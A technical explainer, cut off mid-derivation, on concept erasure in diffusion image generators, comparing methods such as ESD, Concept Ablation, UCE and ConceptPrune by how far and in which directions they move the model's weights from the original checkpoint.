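# How close concept-erased diffusion models stay to their originals in weight space

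## How a concept is erased from an image generator's weights

Concept erasure edits the weights of a trained image generator so that it stops producing one chosen thing, called the target concept, but still produces everything else. The target concept might be the style of Van Gogh or pictures of the Eiffel Tower. Image generators learn from enormous collections of images scraped from the web, and people, including living artists, tend to object to what the models have learned after training has finished. Retraining from scratch takes far more computation than editing the existing model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a filtered dataset took 150,000 GPU-hours. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) reports editing an existing model in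 about five minutes per concept.

Editing a model's weights to erase a concept produces a second checkpoint (a saved set of all the model's weights), usually with the same layout as the first. Each checkpoint can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per weight, where the erased checkpoint usually lies near the original. This closeness affects practical matters, such as whether the average of two checkpoints still works as a model. It also raises the harder question of whether the concept has left the weights at all. Both depend on which weights the editing method changes and how.

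### The image generator

Most research on erasure has used Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model that follows the design Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). An image network, here a U-Net, generates a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and a decoder turns the latent into pixels.

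The image network learns to predict noise. In training, one takes the latent of a real image, mixes in random noise ε at a strength that depends on a timestep t, and adjusts the weights θ so that the network's prediction comes close to the noise:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z, c, t)‖²

Here z is the noisy latent and c the prompt. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of what it predicts at each step. In practice it makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one with the empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

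ε_guided = ε_θ(z, ∅, t) + g [ε_θ(z, c, t) − ε_θ(z, ∅, t)], with g > 1

The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt moves the image. This technique is called classifier-free guidance, and one of the main erasure methods runs it in reverse.

The prompt enters the image network through cross-attention layers. Each of these layers holds two matrices, W_K and W_V, which turn the vector e of a token into a key and a value:

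k = W_K e and v = W_V e

The layer computes a query q for each location in the image. The match between q and k determines how much attention that location gives the token, and the layer then sums the values v in those proportions. Roughly, the key determines where in the image a word has its effect, and the value determines what the effect is. These cross-attention projections are a small part of the network, but they give "Van Gogh" its visual meaning, and several erasure methods change only these projections.

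### Training against the concept

Gandikota and colleagues named their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It needs no images, only a short text description of the concept. A frozen copy of the original network sits beside the copy under training. Write ε0 for the predictions of the frozen original and εe for those of the network under training. At each step the network under training partly denoises a random latent with the target's prompt c, which gives a half-finished picture z. The frozen original then predicts the noise in z twice, with c and with the empty prompt. ESD combines the two predictions and trains the edited network to satisfy

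εe(z, c, t) ← ε0(z, ∅, t) − η [ε0(z, c, t) − ε0(z, ∅, t)]

The bracketed term is the same as in guidance, but the sign in front of it is flipped, and η sets how strongly the model is steered away from the concept. The formula comes from requiring the edited model to produce an image x with a probability proportional to P(x) / P(c|x)^η, so that an image becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept c.

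Suppose that for one entry of the latent, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The difference is 0.3. With η = 1, the training target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is as far from the unprompted prediction as 0.5 was, but in the opposite direction. ESD therefore trains the network to steer away from the style when the prompt names it, rather than just to ignore those words.

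The published runs trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 1,000 gradient steps, with one example per step and a learning rate of 0.00001. The loss has no term for other concepts, so whether the model retains them depends on how short the training is and which weights it can change.

### Redirecting the target to an anchor

ESD also does not specify what the model should draw instead, so the results can be odd. In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) erased the Eiffel Tower from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods, and the ESD model produced images unrelated to the prompt.

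In Concept Ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, the user names the replacement in advance. This anchor concept is typically a broader category that contains the target: "painting" for Van Gogh, "cat" for the internet-famous Grumpy Cat. The aim is that the edited model's images for the target prompt should follow the same distribution as the original model's images for the anchor prompt. Kumari and colleagues measure the gap between the two distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, and show that minimising it comes down to matching noise predictions. With a for the anchor prompt, the loss they train on is

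L = E w_t ‖sg[εe(z, a, t)] − εe(z, c, t)‖

where w_t is a weight that depends on the timestep and sg means that no gradient flows through the first term. Strictly, the first term should come from the frozen original. Keeping two large networks in memory is costly, however, so Kumari and colleagues take the anchor prediction from the network under training, on the assumption that its behaviour on the anchor barely changes. The method thus presupposes some closeness to the original from the start, at least in how the model behaves on the anchor.

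The training data are synthetic. For Grumpy Cat, ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts about cats, the original model generated 1,000 images from them, and the researchers replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the text. A second version of the method trains on these mismatched pairs with the ordinary noise loss instead of matching predictions. It learned more slowly and did worse on characters such as R2D2. In both versions, an extra loss on correctly labelled anchor images protects the anchor concept (here, "cat"), which would otherwise be at risk because the word "cat" is part of "Grumpy Cat".

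Kumari and colleagues also tried maximising the ordinary training loss on the target concept while penalising distance from the original weights. This damaged neighbouring concepts, so the penalty evidently does not replace a sensible choice of what the model should generate instead of the target.

### Solving for the projections directly

ESD and Concept Ablation both run the whole image network many times and compare what comes out at the end. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, compare only what comes out of a single matrix. Their method, UCE, takes the embedding e_i of each target concept, the embedding a_i of its anchor and the embeddings p_j of concepts to preserve. For each cross-attention projection, with original value W0, it looks for the matrix W that minimises

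Σ_i ‖W e_i − W0 a_i‖² + Σ_j ‖W p_j − W0 p_j‖²

The first sum is small when the new matrix maps "Van Gogh" close to where the old matrix mapped "art". The second is small when the new matrix maps every preserved concept close to where the old one did. Both sums are quadratic in W, so the minimum has an explicit formula, which also bounds the rank of the change (the number of independent directions in which it acts). The calculation uses only text embeddings and the old matrices, without gradient descent or images. Gandikota and colleagues report that an edit takes less than a minute.

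Later work often writes the same problem with the change in the weights, ΔW, as the unknown. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the matrix W as W0 + ΔW, which reduces the second sum to the size of ΔW applied to the preserved embeddings. Preservation then means that ΔW should have no effect on those embeddings. *Empty SPACE* (2026) includes a third term in the objective, which helps preservation and guarantees that the matrix inverse in the solution exists.

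UCE scales well up to a point. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and listed the rest for preservation. The original model had a CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, of 31.32 on ordinary prompts. Erasing 100 artists lowered the score to 30.08. Erasing 500 lowered it to 21.06, and image quality collapsed.

The choice of anchor matters more than one would guess from the objective. When Fuchi and Takagi erased the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" as the anchor, prompts for the tower produced Parisian cityscapes, which is a reasonable outcome. With "impressionism" as the anchor for Monet, UCE produced images much like the unedited model's, and they doubted that it had erased the style at all. The model's representation of impressionism includes Monet's style, so redirecting one to the other changed little. Such an edit will stay close to the original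 weights because it barely alters the concept, so comparisons of distance should first check that the erasure worked.

### Pruning, and which weights each method changes

A fourth method sets weights to zero. In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) look for weights in the feed-forward layers of the U-Net that matter more for the target concept than for a neutral prompt. They run pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat" through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and record the activations. A weight's importance is its absolute value times the size of the activations that reach it. They select a weight if it ranks among the most important in its row for the target prompts and scores higher for those prompts than for the neutral ones. They collect these weights over the early denoising steps, usually the first ten of fifty, and set them all to zero. They report that this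 zeroes about 0.12% of the model's weights and requires no training.

Fuchi and Takagi leave the U-Net alone and edit the text encoder. They maximise the noise loss on four images of the target and stop after a few passes, which takes seven or eight seconds. The methods therefore put their changes in quite different places:

| Method | Weights that change |
|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention modules of the U-Net |
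| ESD-u | U-Net weights outside cross-attention |
| Concept Ablation | One of three options: W_K and W_V; the text embedding; the full U-Net |
| UCE | W_K and W_V |
| ConceptPrune | Second matrix of the U-Net's feed-forward layers, a small share of entries |
| Fuchi and Takagi | Feed-forward layers and last self-attention layer of the text encoder |

ESD comes in two variants because Gandikota and colleagues found that the same training target has different effects in different layers. Training only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) removes the Van Gogh style when the prompt names him and hardly changes other artists' styles. Training the remaining layers (ESD-u) also removes traces of his style from images in other artists' styles, because those layers affect how an image looks whatever the prompt contains. Kumari and colleagues found that when they tuned only the text embedding, a small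 spelling mistake in the prompt was enough to bring the target back. Tuning W_K and W_V held up against misspellings but slightly degraded related concepts.

### LoRA

Fine-tuning need not store a full new matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix W0 and learn only an addition to it, as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank of the add-on, and one picks it to be much smaller than d and k. Take a matrix of 768 by 768, which has 589,824 entries. At rank 4, B and A have 768 × 4 = 3,072 entries each, 6,144 together, or about 1% of the full matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. (Implementations also multiply BA by a fixed constant, which one can absorb into B.)

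Hu and colleagues developed LoRA for language models. They hypothesized that the change a weight matrix needs for a new task has low rank even when the matrix itself does not. In GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank is 12,288. Users can keep a LoRA as a separate file or add BA to the original weights W0, which lets the model run as fast as it did before.

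Users of image generators train LoRAs to add styles and characters, and may want to load a LoRA made for the original model into an erased checkpoint. The erasure itself can also take the form of a LoRA. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes EraseAnything, a method for the FLUX model, as tuning LoRA weights with an adapted ESD loss and a penalty on attention to the target concept's tokens.

### Newer model families

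ESD, Concept Ablation, UCE and ConceptPrune date from 2023 and 2024, and their designers tested them on Stable Diffusion, mostly versions 1.x. Later image generators are built differently. *EraseAnything++* (2026) names Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which has 12 billion weights, as the main examples. Both replace the U-Net with a transformer, and Stable Diffusion 3 processes text and image together as sequences of embeddings. Both also use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise that older models predict. The velocity is the direction that moves a noisy latent along a path towards a clean image.

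Sources disagree about how well the older erasure methods apply to newer models. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls ESD incompatible with FLUX because ESD works on predicted noise. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) replace the noise predictions in the ESD loss with velocities, leave the rest unchanged, and run it. They seem to be right that ESD can be adapted, since the formula only needs a prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the incompatibility seems to be limited to the original implementation. UCE has to edit different layers, because FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 lack the separate cross-attention modules of the U-Net. Ziv and Sharif apply such edits to the initial layers that project the text into the network. *Double Projections* reports that UCE on FLUX suppressed most of the object classes tested but left traces of "church"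 and "gas pump".

Ziv and Sharif caution that the assumptions behind the older methods may not hold on the newer models. Likewise, a weight distance measured in the cross-attention projections of a U-Net is weak evidence about FLUX, where even the edit is made in a different place.

### The weight difference

Let θ0 stand for all the weights of the original checkpoint, as one long list of numbers, and θe for those of the erased one. The weight difference is

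Δ = θe − θ0

and for a single matrix ΔW = We − W0. (Researchers who add and subtract such differences between models call them task vectors.) The method fixes some features of Δ in advance. For UCE it is zero everywhere outside W_K and W_V. For ConceptPrune each non-zero entry is exactly the original weight with its sign reversed. For an erasure trained as a LoRA, ΔW is BA.

The definition requires two checkpoints of the same shape, which excludes some recent work. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) replaces the layer between the text encoder and the image network with a module that has a wider internal layer, so the weights of that part can't be subtracted entry by entry. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) corrects the predicted velocity during generation and leaves the original weights unchanged, so Δ is zero.

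Rearranging the definition gives θ0 = θe − Δ, which holds up to rounding for every method in the table, however thorough the erasure. Hu and colleagues treat the same identity as a convenience of LoRA, because subtracting BA restores the old matrix so that another add-on can be applied. The identity proves very little about erasure, since anyone who computes Δ by subtraction must already have θ0, a model that draws the concept. It also does not contradict the claim of Gandikota and colleagues that access to the weights does not let a user get around ESD, because that claim concerns people who have only θe.

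Only measurement can show how large Δ is relative to θ0 and whether it spreads over many directions or a few, because the definition determines neither. The same is true of whether an erased checkpoint θe stays erased when someone averages it with the original or loads a LoRA trained on θ0.

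## How far erasure moves the weights, and why not further

Researchers measure the distance between an erased checkpoint and its original in several ways, and the same two models can look close by one measure and far apart by another.

### Measuring the distance

The relative change of a single matrix is the size of its change divided by the size of the original:

r = ‖We − W0‖_F / ‖W0‖_F

The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A relative change of 0.01 means that the change is a hundredth as large as the matrix, measured by this norm. Because relative change has no units, it can be compared across layers of different sizes.

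Parameter drift covers the whole model at once. It is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two checkpoints:

d = ‖θe − θ0‖₂

If r_ℓ is the relative change of matrix W_ℓ, and all the weights sit in matrices, the two measures are linked by

d² = Σ_ℓ r_ℓ² ‖W_ℓ‖_F²

Large matrices therefore dominate the drift, and a big relative change in a small matrix can have little effect on it. Drift also grows with the size of the model. If every weight moves by the same amount, a model with four times as many weights has twice the drift, so raw drift values for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 1.5 can't be compared directly.

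The share of weights touched is the fraction of weights that differ at all, whatever the amount.

These measures can conflict. For example, a model might have two matrices, a large one with 1,000,000 entries and norm 100, and a small one with 10,000 entries and norm 10. Edit A changes every entry of the large matrix slightly, and its change has norm 2. Edit B changes 100 entries of the small matrix, and its change has norm 1.

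| Measure | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest relative change in any matrix | 2% | 10% |
| Parameter drift | 2 | 1 |
| Share of weights touched | 99% | 0.01% |

Edit B is closer to the original by drift and by share, and edit A is closer by relative change.

Drift and the share of weights changed can also rank edits differently. If the 0.12% of weights that ConceptPrune sets to zero are of average size, the drift is √0.0012, or about 3.5% of the norm of the whole original model. The real figure is probably higher, since the method favours weights with large absolute values. An edit that changed every weight by 1% of its value would have a drift of only 1%.

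None of these measures shows whether the erasure worked. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, erased everyday classes such as "airplane" and "cat" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, then used a classifier to check for the erased class in the new images. On average across five classes, the classifier found it in 97.72% of images from the Concept Ablation models and 14.00% of those from the UCE models, compared with 98.07% for the unedited model. The weight distance of those Concept Ablation models therefore doesn't show how far a successful erasure moves the weights.

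### Published measurements

The broadest measurement comes from *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents TRACER, a tool that infers from the weight difference which concepts someone has erased. To find which matrices an edit changed, TRACER computes the relative change of each and keeps those above 10⁻⁸, a cutoff meant to exclude numerical noise. Deng and colleagues report that this cutoff is four orders of magnitude below the smallest relative change in their experiments, so the least-changed edited matrix moved by roughly 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%.

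The experiments covered twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including ESD, UCE and ConceptPrune, and further methods on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and two video generators. This range makes 10⁻⁴ a useful floor, but it should not be read as a typical value. It comes from the matrix that changed least in any model, and a method that trains many layers will hardly change some of them.

Rounding alone can produce a relative change of about 10⁻⁴. Many people store checkpoints in half precision, which keeps about three significant digits per weight, and rounding a matrix from single to half precision changes it by roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴. Anyone measuring a weight difference should therefore compare checkpoints stored in the same precision, because rounding could otherwise hide the smallest real changes.

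Norms of the weight change are hard to find for individual erasure methods, whether for ESD and UCE on Stable Diffusion or for erasures on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. They are also hard to find for ordinary fine-tunes, such as a model trained on a new art style. Without those for comparison, one cannot tell whether erasure moves the weights less than other training of the same length. But one can estimate roughly how large a change to expect.

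### Why a small change is enough

Consider an edit to one cross-attention projection that has to send the target's embedding e exactly where the old matrix sent the anchor's embedding a. The condition is We e = W0 a, or in terms of the change,

ΔW e = W0 (a − e)

Many matrices ΔW satisfy this. The smallest of them has the norm

‖ΔW‖_F = ‖W0 (a − e)‖ / ‖e‖

because no matrix can stretch a vector by more than its own Frobenius norm. The numerator is the distance between the places where the original matrix puts the target and the anchor. If they are already close together, the edit can be tiny, as with Monet and "impressionism".

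To turn this into a relative change, suppose that W0 stretches all directions about equally. A matrix with k columns then stretches any vector by about ‖W0‖_F / √k, which gives

r ≈ (‖a − e‖ / ‖e‖) / √k

In Stable Diffusion 1.x the token vectors have 768 entries, and √768 is about 28. If the target and anchor differ by half the length of the target's embedding, the relative change is 0.5 / 28, or just under 2%. The change is small because the word occupies one direction out of 768. This estimate is rough because real text embeddings are far from evenly spread, and Deng and colleagues observe that a few directions carry much of what a whole vocabulary has in common.

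In theory such an edit can be complete. *TRACE* (2025) proves this for edits that make the key and value of a concept's token identical to those of a neutral token. For any prompt with the concept, the edited model then generates images from the same distribution as the original model does for the prompt with the neutral word in its place. The proof shows that nothing differs at any attention layer or denoising step, but it seems to require each token's vector to depend on that token alone. Stable Diffusion's text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vectors of later words in a prompt also carry traces of "Van Gogh", and the theorem can hold only approximately there.

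Methods that train the network have no such formula, but they start at θ0 and run only briefly. ESD's 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 allow a rough estimate of how far a weight moves. With Adam, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. If every step pushed a weight the same way, which is unrealistic, it would move about 0.01. If the steps went up and down at random, it would move about √1000 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0003. For a matrix whose entries are typically around 0.03 in size, these are relative changes of 33% and 1%.

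Even 1,000 steps may be more than erasing a concept requires. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) stopped Concept Ablation as soon as the target disappeared from 99% of test images, which took 300 to 400 steps for a single concept.

Most methods also penalise damage to other concepts, which tends to keep the weights near the original. The penalty usually applies to the network's behaviour. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) adds to the loss the squared difference between the edited and original networks' noise predictions for neutral prompts. It also trains only the highest-scoring weights, where a weight's score is the absolute value of the weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Training the top 5% gave the best balance between erasing and preserving. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion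 Concept Erasure* (2026) also has separate preservation losses, and its tests include FLUX.

One can also penalise the weight change itself. Li and colleagues add ‖ΔW‖² to one of their calculations, for the practical purpose of making it converge. Whether such a penalty protects a model as well as a penalty on its behaviour is an empirical matter, and an ablation by Sun and colleagues bears on it. Their method preserves general ability by holding the matrices' outputs steady on text tokens from a collection of about 30,000 captions. In one variant they replaced this term with a plain penalty on the distance from the original matrix, and left the protection for closely related concepts in place. They then erased 100 concepts at once:

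| Preservation term | Target still recognised | Other concepts recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on caption tokens | 3.44% | 94.42% | 18.33 |
| Distance from the original weights | 6.72% | 94.32% | 22.76 |

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of two sets of images, here generated from ordinary captions by the edited and original models, and a lower score is better. The distance penalty did about as well on the concepts in the retention test but worse on general image quality, and it erased less thoroughly. This agrees with Kumari and colleagues' earlier finding that penalising weight distance did not prevent damage to neighbouring concepts. Staying close to the original weights seems to be mostly a by-product of preserving behaviour, and a rather imprecise way to preserve it when used alone.

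### Erasing concepts together or one after another

The most informative measurements of drift come from models that have had several concepts erased. In practice, removal requests would arrive over time. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of handling them. In simultaneous erasure, the developer returns to θ0 after each new request and erases all the concepts requested so far in a single run. In sequential erasure, the developer continues from the checkpoint left by the previous erasure and erases only the new concept.

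Lee and colleagues started with a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 60 art styles and 20 kinds of object that comes with classifiers for both. Before any erasure, the classifiers recognised the requested style or object in more than 98% of the model's images. Lee and colleagues erased 12 styles in random order and, in a separate series, 12 objects. After each erasure, they measured retention on 12 other styles and 8 other objects that were never targeted. As a baseline for the drift, they also erased each concept separately, starting from θ0 each time.

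For Concept Ablation, both strategies produced about the same drift after the first request. Over six requests, the drift grew steeply with every request under sequential erasure but stayed nearly constant under simultaneous erasure, at about the level of a model that had lost a single concept. Lee and colleagues plot the drift as shades on a heat map and describe it in words, so their results show how the drift grew but not its absolute size.

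The drift stays surprisingly flat for simultaneous erasure. Suppose that erasing one concept alone moves the weights by a distance s. Six separate changes of this size would add up to a drift of √6 × s, about 2.4 s, if they were perpendicular, and 6 s if they all pointed the same way. The drift from joint training stayed near s, so joint training evidently produces one modest change that erases all six concepts, which a series of separate runs does not.

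Models retained fewer of their other concepts as their weights drifted further from the original. Concept Ablation and EraseDiff both did well on the first request. As the sequence went on, the models kept passing the erasure test but quickly lost styles and objects that nobody had asked to remove. After 12 requests, the sequentially edited Concept Ablation model no longer produced meaningful images. Such a model passes the erasure test trivially, because the classifier cannot detect Van Gogh's style in a meaningless image. Simultaneous erasure preserved the other concepts much better.

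Another possible explanation is that the sequential models trained for longer. In the original runs, sequential erasure used a fixed number of steps per concept, while simultaneous erasure stopped once it had succeeded. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same rule for both, checking every 100 steps and stopping at 99% erasure. The total steps were as follows.

| Concepts erased | Sequential | Simultaneous |
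|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 2,100 |

Each step count for simultaneous erasure seems to come from a separate run starting at θ0, which would explain why erasing four concepts could take fewer steps than erasing three. At six concepts, both strategies had used 2,100 steps, but the sequential model had drifted substantially more. This makes training time an unlikely explanation for the gap, although the step counts match only at six concepts and the control covers only Concept Ablation.

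Lee and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possibility is that errors build up because Concept Ablation takes its anchor prediction from the network under training. In sequential erasure, the second run inherits any error the first introduced into "painting" and uses it as the new standard, and the third run inherits both errors. Simultaneous erasure always starts with an intact anchor. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and it would not account for a similar collapse in methods that use a frozen copy of the original.

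If a developer answered six requests as they came in, simultaneous erasure would require all six runs in the right-hand column, a total of 5,600 steps, compared with 2,100 for sequential erasure.

### The bound on retention loss

Why should distance from θ0 have anything to do with retention? Lee and colleagues give a mathematical argument. Let L(θ) be the retention loss, meaning the ordinary noise-prediction loss on images of the concepts that the model should keep. For a small change Δ, a Taylor expansion around the original weights gives

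L(θe) − L(θ0) ≈ ∇L(θ0)·Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

The gradient ∇L(θ0) lists the slope of the loss along each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Replacing both products by their largest possible values yields the bound:

|L(θe) − L(θ0)| ≤ ‖∇L(θ0)‖ ‖Δ‖ + ½ ‖H‖ ‖Δ‖²

In the first term, the drift ‖Δ‖ multiplies the slope. The slope at θ0 should be small because the original model was trained at length to lower this kind of loss. It will not be exactly zero, since training stops before reaching a perfect minimum and covers more than the retained concepts.

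The second term multiplies the squared drift by half the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, so it is small near θ0 and exceeds the first term further out. With a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.02, a drift of 2 permits a change in loss of 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, and a drift of 4 permits 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Doubling the drift more than triples the permitted change, which would fit a model that still works after one or two erasure requests but fails after more.

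The expansion leaves out all higher-order terms, so the inequality is strictly valid only if ‖H‖ stands for the greatest curvature anywhere on the line from θ0 to θe. The inequality also gives only an upper bound on damage. A small drift guarantees little damage if the constants are small, but a large drift need not cause any. Lee and colleagues write that the loss grows in proportion to the drift, which an upper bound cannot establish. *TRACE* makes a similar claim about outputs, that a small and local edit shifts the images for unrelated prompts only by a proportionally small amount.

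Lee and colleagues did check the curvature. They added random perturbations δ to the weights and measured how much the gradient changed per unit of distance:

M = ‖∇L(θ + δ) − ∇L(θ)‖ / ‖δ‖

In the first version of the paper, M averaged 0.004 at the smallest noise scale (0.01), 0.012 at a scale of 0.04 and 0.027 at 0.80. For a network with random weights, M was too large for the computer's number format. The ICLR 2026 version has a more careful test, which scales the perturbations to the norm of the weights and computes both gradients on the same images, noise and timesteps. It also includes models that each had one concept erased. Again, M was low close to the reference model and higher and more variable further away.

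This shows that the loss is flat in most directions, which is less than the bound requires. If a loss had a million directions, one with curvature 1 and the rest perfectly flat, a random perturbation would point almost entirely along flat directions, and M would be about 0.001 even though ‖H‖ is 1. Erasure training also searches for directions that strongly affect the model, so the perturbation it produces is not random.

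I think the most serious difficulty for any explanation by distance alone is that the same inequality applies to the target. If L is the loss on images of Van Gogh's paintings, a small Δ also limits how much L can change, yet the erasure has to change it a lot.

The two facts can both be true only if the loss for Van Gogh is steep or sharply curved along Δ and the loss for other concepts is not. The direction of the change therefore separates the erased concept from the retained ones, and the drift only sets the scale.

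Experiments by Lee and colleagues support both claims. When erasing concepts one after another, they penalized the size of each update, using the sum of absolute changes in one version and the sum of squares in another. In a separate test, they let training change only the weights most important to the erasure. They also merged independently erased models. All of these methods reduced drift and improved retention, which is better evidence that drift matters than a correlation between the two. But after styles were erased, objects recovered well but other styles recovered much less.

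The reason lies in the projections. For a target embedding e and another concept's embedding p,

‖ΔW e − ΔW p‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ ‖e − p‖

so a concept whose embedding lies close to the target's receives nearly the same shift. When Lee and colleagues erased the style "Abstractionism", retention of the other styles fell as their text embeddings became more similar to it. Their best remedy for related concepts was to remove from each update the part that acts on the embeddings of those concepts. That restricts where the change acts and sets no limit on its size. Li and colleagues compute a comparable quantity for individual concepts, the "prior shift" ‖ΔW p‖², and use it to pick out the concepts that most need protection.

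The retention loss is an average over many concepts, so it can barely change even when the model gets much worse at one of them. *DriftScope* (2026) reports that, after both erasure and ordinary customisation, classification accuracy for some unrelated classes fell by up to 18.9 points while standard image-quality scores stayed flat.

### Halving the weights and rotating them

An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows more clearly that the size of a weight change does not determine its effect on the output. They changed the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers in three ways and had the model draw a cat. Multiplying the matrices by 0.5 had a negligible effect on the cat. Applying one small rotation to all columns of a matrix together, W → QW, clearly changed what the model drew. Rotating each column independently ruined the image quality.

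Halving a matrix gives a relative change of 50%, far above the 2% or so estimated earlier for redirecting a word. Rotating every column by an angle φ gives a relative change of 2 sin(φ/2), which is 9% at 5 degrees, 17% at 10 degrees and 50% at 29 degrees. Unless the "small" rotation exceeded 29 degrees, the halved model, which still drew its cat, was further from the original than the rotated model, which did not.

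The way attention works may explain why halving does so little. If the match scores for "cat" and "sofa" at some location in the image are 4 and 2, "cat" gets about 7.4 times as much weight as "sofa", because attention depends on the exponentials of the scores. Halving the keys reduces the scores to 2 and 1, but "cat" still gets about 2.7 times as much weight. The halved values are shorter but point the same way, so later layers can still respond to them as a cat. Rotating the values changes their direction, and the later layers, which have not rotated, respond to them differently.

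Sun and colleagues conclude that the direction of the weights carries a concept's meaning and that their magnitude matters little. Their evidence comes from one concept, judged by looking at the images. The conclusion also cannot hold at every scale, since multiplying the matrices by zero removes the prompt's influence. Still, one clear case is enough to show that relative change does not rank edits by their effect.

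Weights can even move far without changing the model's output. Applying the same rotation Q to an attention head's query and key matrices leaves every match score unchanged, because (Qq)·(Qk) = q·k. A 90-degree rotation moves each matrix by 141% of its norm, yet the model draws exactly the same pictures apart from rounding. Nothing in erasure training favors such coordinated changes, because they don't reduce the loss. Distance is therefore more informative for a checkpoint trained briefly from θ0 than for two arbitrary models, though it remains an indirect measure. *AEGIS* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the original and erased models' noise predictions for the same concept, so weight changes that don't affect those predictions count as zero.

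Sun and colleagues built their erasure method on the rotation result. The method multiplies each edited matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which leaves the edited matrix's norm unchanged. An explicit formula determines the orthogonal matrix so that the target lands near its anchor and other concepts stay in place. In the test on five everyday classes, the classifier found the erased class in 4.61% of the images, down from 98.07%, and recognised the other classes in 98.68%, compared with 98.69% for the original model.

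## The directions of the weight change

Researchers often describe an erasure as a low-rank change to the weights. For some methods, such as UCE, this follows from the formula that produces the edit. That proof does not apply to others, such as ESD, so one has to measure the edited matrices to find out whether the change is low-rank.

### Rank and singular values

One can write any change to a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

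ΔW = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Here u and v are column vectors of unit length, and the superscript T turns a column into a row. Each piece maps one input direction v to one output direction u, and the singular value σ is the strength of that mapping. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the spectrum is the full list of singular values from largest to smallest. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the spectrum shows how the size of a change is divided among its directions.

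Rounding in a stored checkpoint makes almost every singular value of the weight change slightly larger than zero. Measuring rank therefore means counting the directions that account for most of the change, which is roughly what researchers call effective rank.

### Edits with a rank fixed by their formula

For UCE, a few lines of algebra settle the rank. Take one target embedding e, its anchor embedding a and the embeddings p_j of the concepts to preserve. Write v* = W0 a for the output that the edited matrix should give for the target, and

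N = e eᵀ + Σ_j p_j p_jᵀ

Setting the derivative of the UCE objective to zero gives a condition on the new matrix W:

W N = v* eᵀ + Σ_j W0 p_j p_jᵀ

The old matrix satisfies W0 N = W0 e eᵀ + Σ_j W0 p_j p_jᵀ. When one line is subtracted from the other, the preserved concepts cancel:

ΔW = (v* − W0 e) eᵀ N⁻¹

The weight change is a column times a row, so its rank is one. The column, v* − W0 e, is the difference between the desired output for the target concept and its original output. The row, eᵀ N⁻¹, determines which inputs the edit affects. Preserving more concepts does not raise the rank, because those concepts appear only in N, which changes the direction of the row.

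With n target embeddings the same steps give a sum of n such terms,

ΔW = Σ_i (v*_i − W0 e_i) e_iᵀ N⁻¹

and the rank is at most n. The terms are not independent edits, because N now contains all the targets. (In contrast, *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models* (2024) trains a separate weight increment for each concept.) The bound is also empty once n reaches 768, the length of a token vector.

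The bound is a count of embeddings, and a concept can have several. UCE's official code uses only the last token of a phrase, so for "golf ball" it edits "ball". The model then receives something like "golf sphere", which it still tends to draw as a golf ball. The edit has exactly the rank that the theorem predicts, but it acts along the wrong input direction.

### A complete redirection with a 3.6% change

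Let W0 be the 768 by 768 identity matrix and e a vector of length 1, so that W0 e = e. Let the desired output v* also have length 1 and lie at 60 degrees to e. The tips of the two vectors form an equilateral triangle with the origin, so v* − W0 e has length 1 as well. If there are no other concepts to protect, the smallest edit that sends e to v* is

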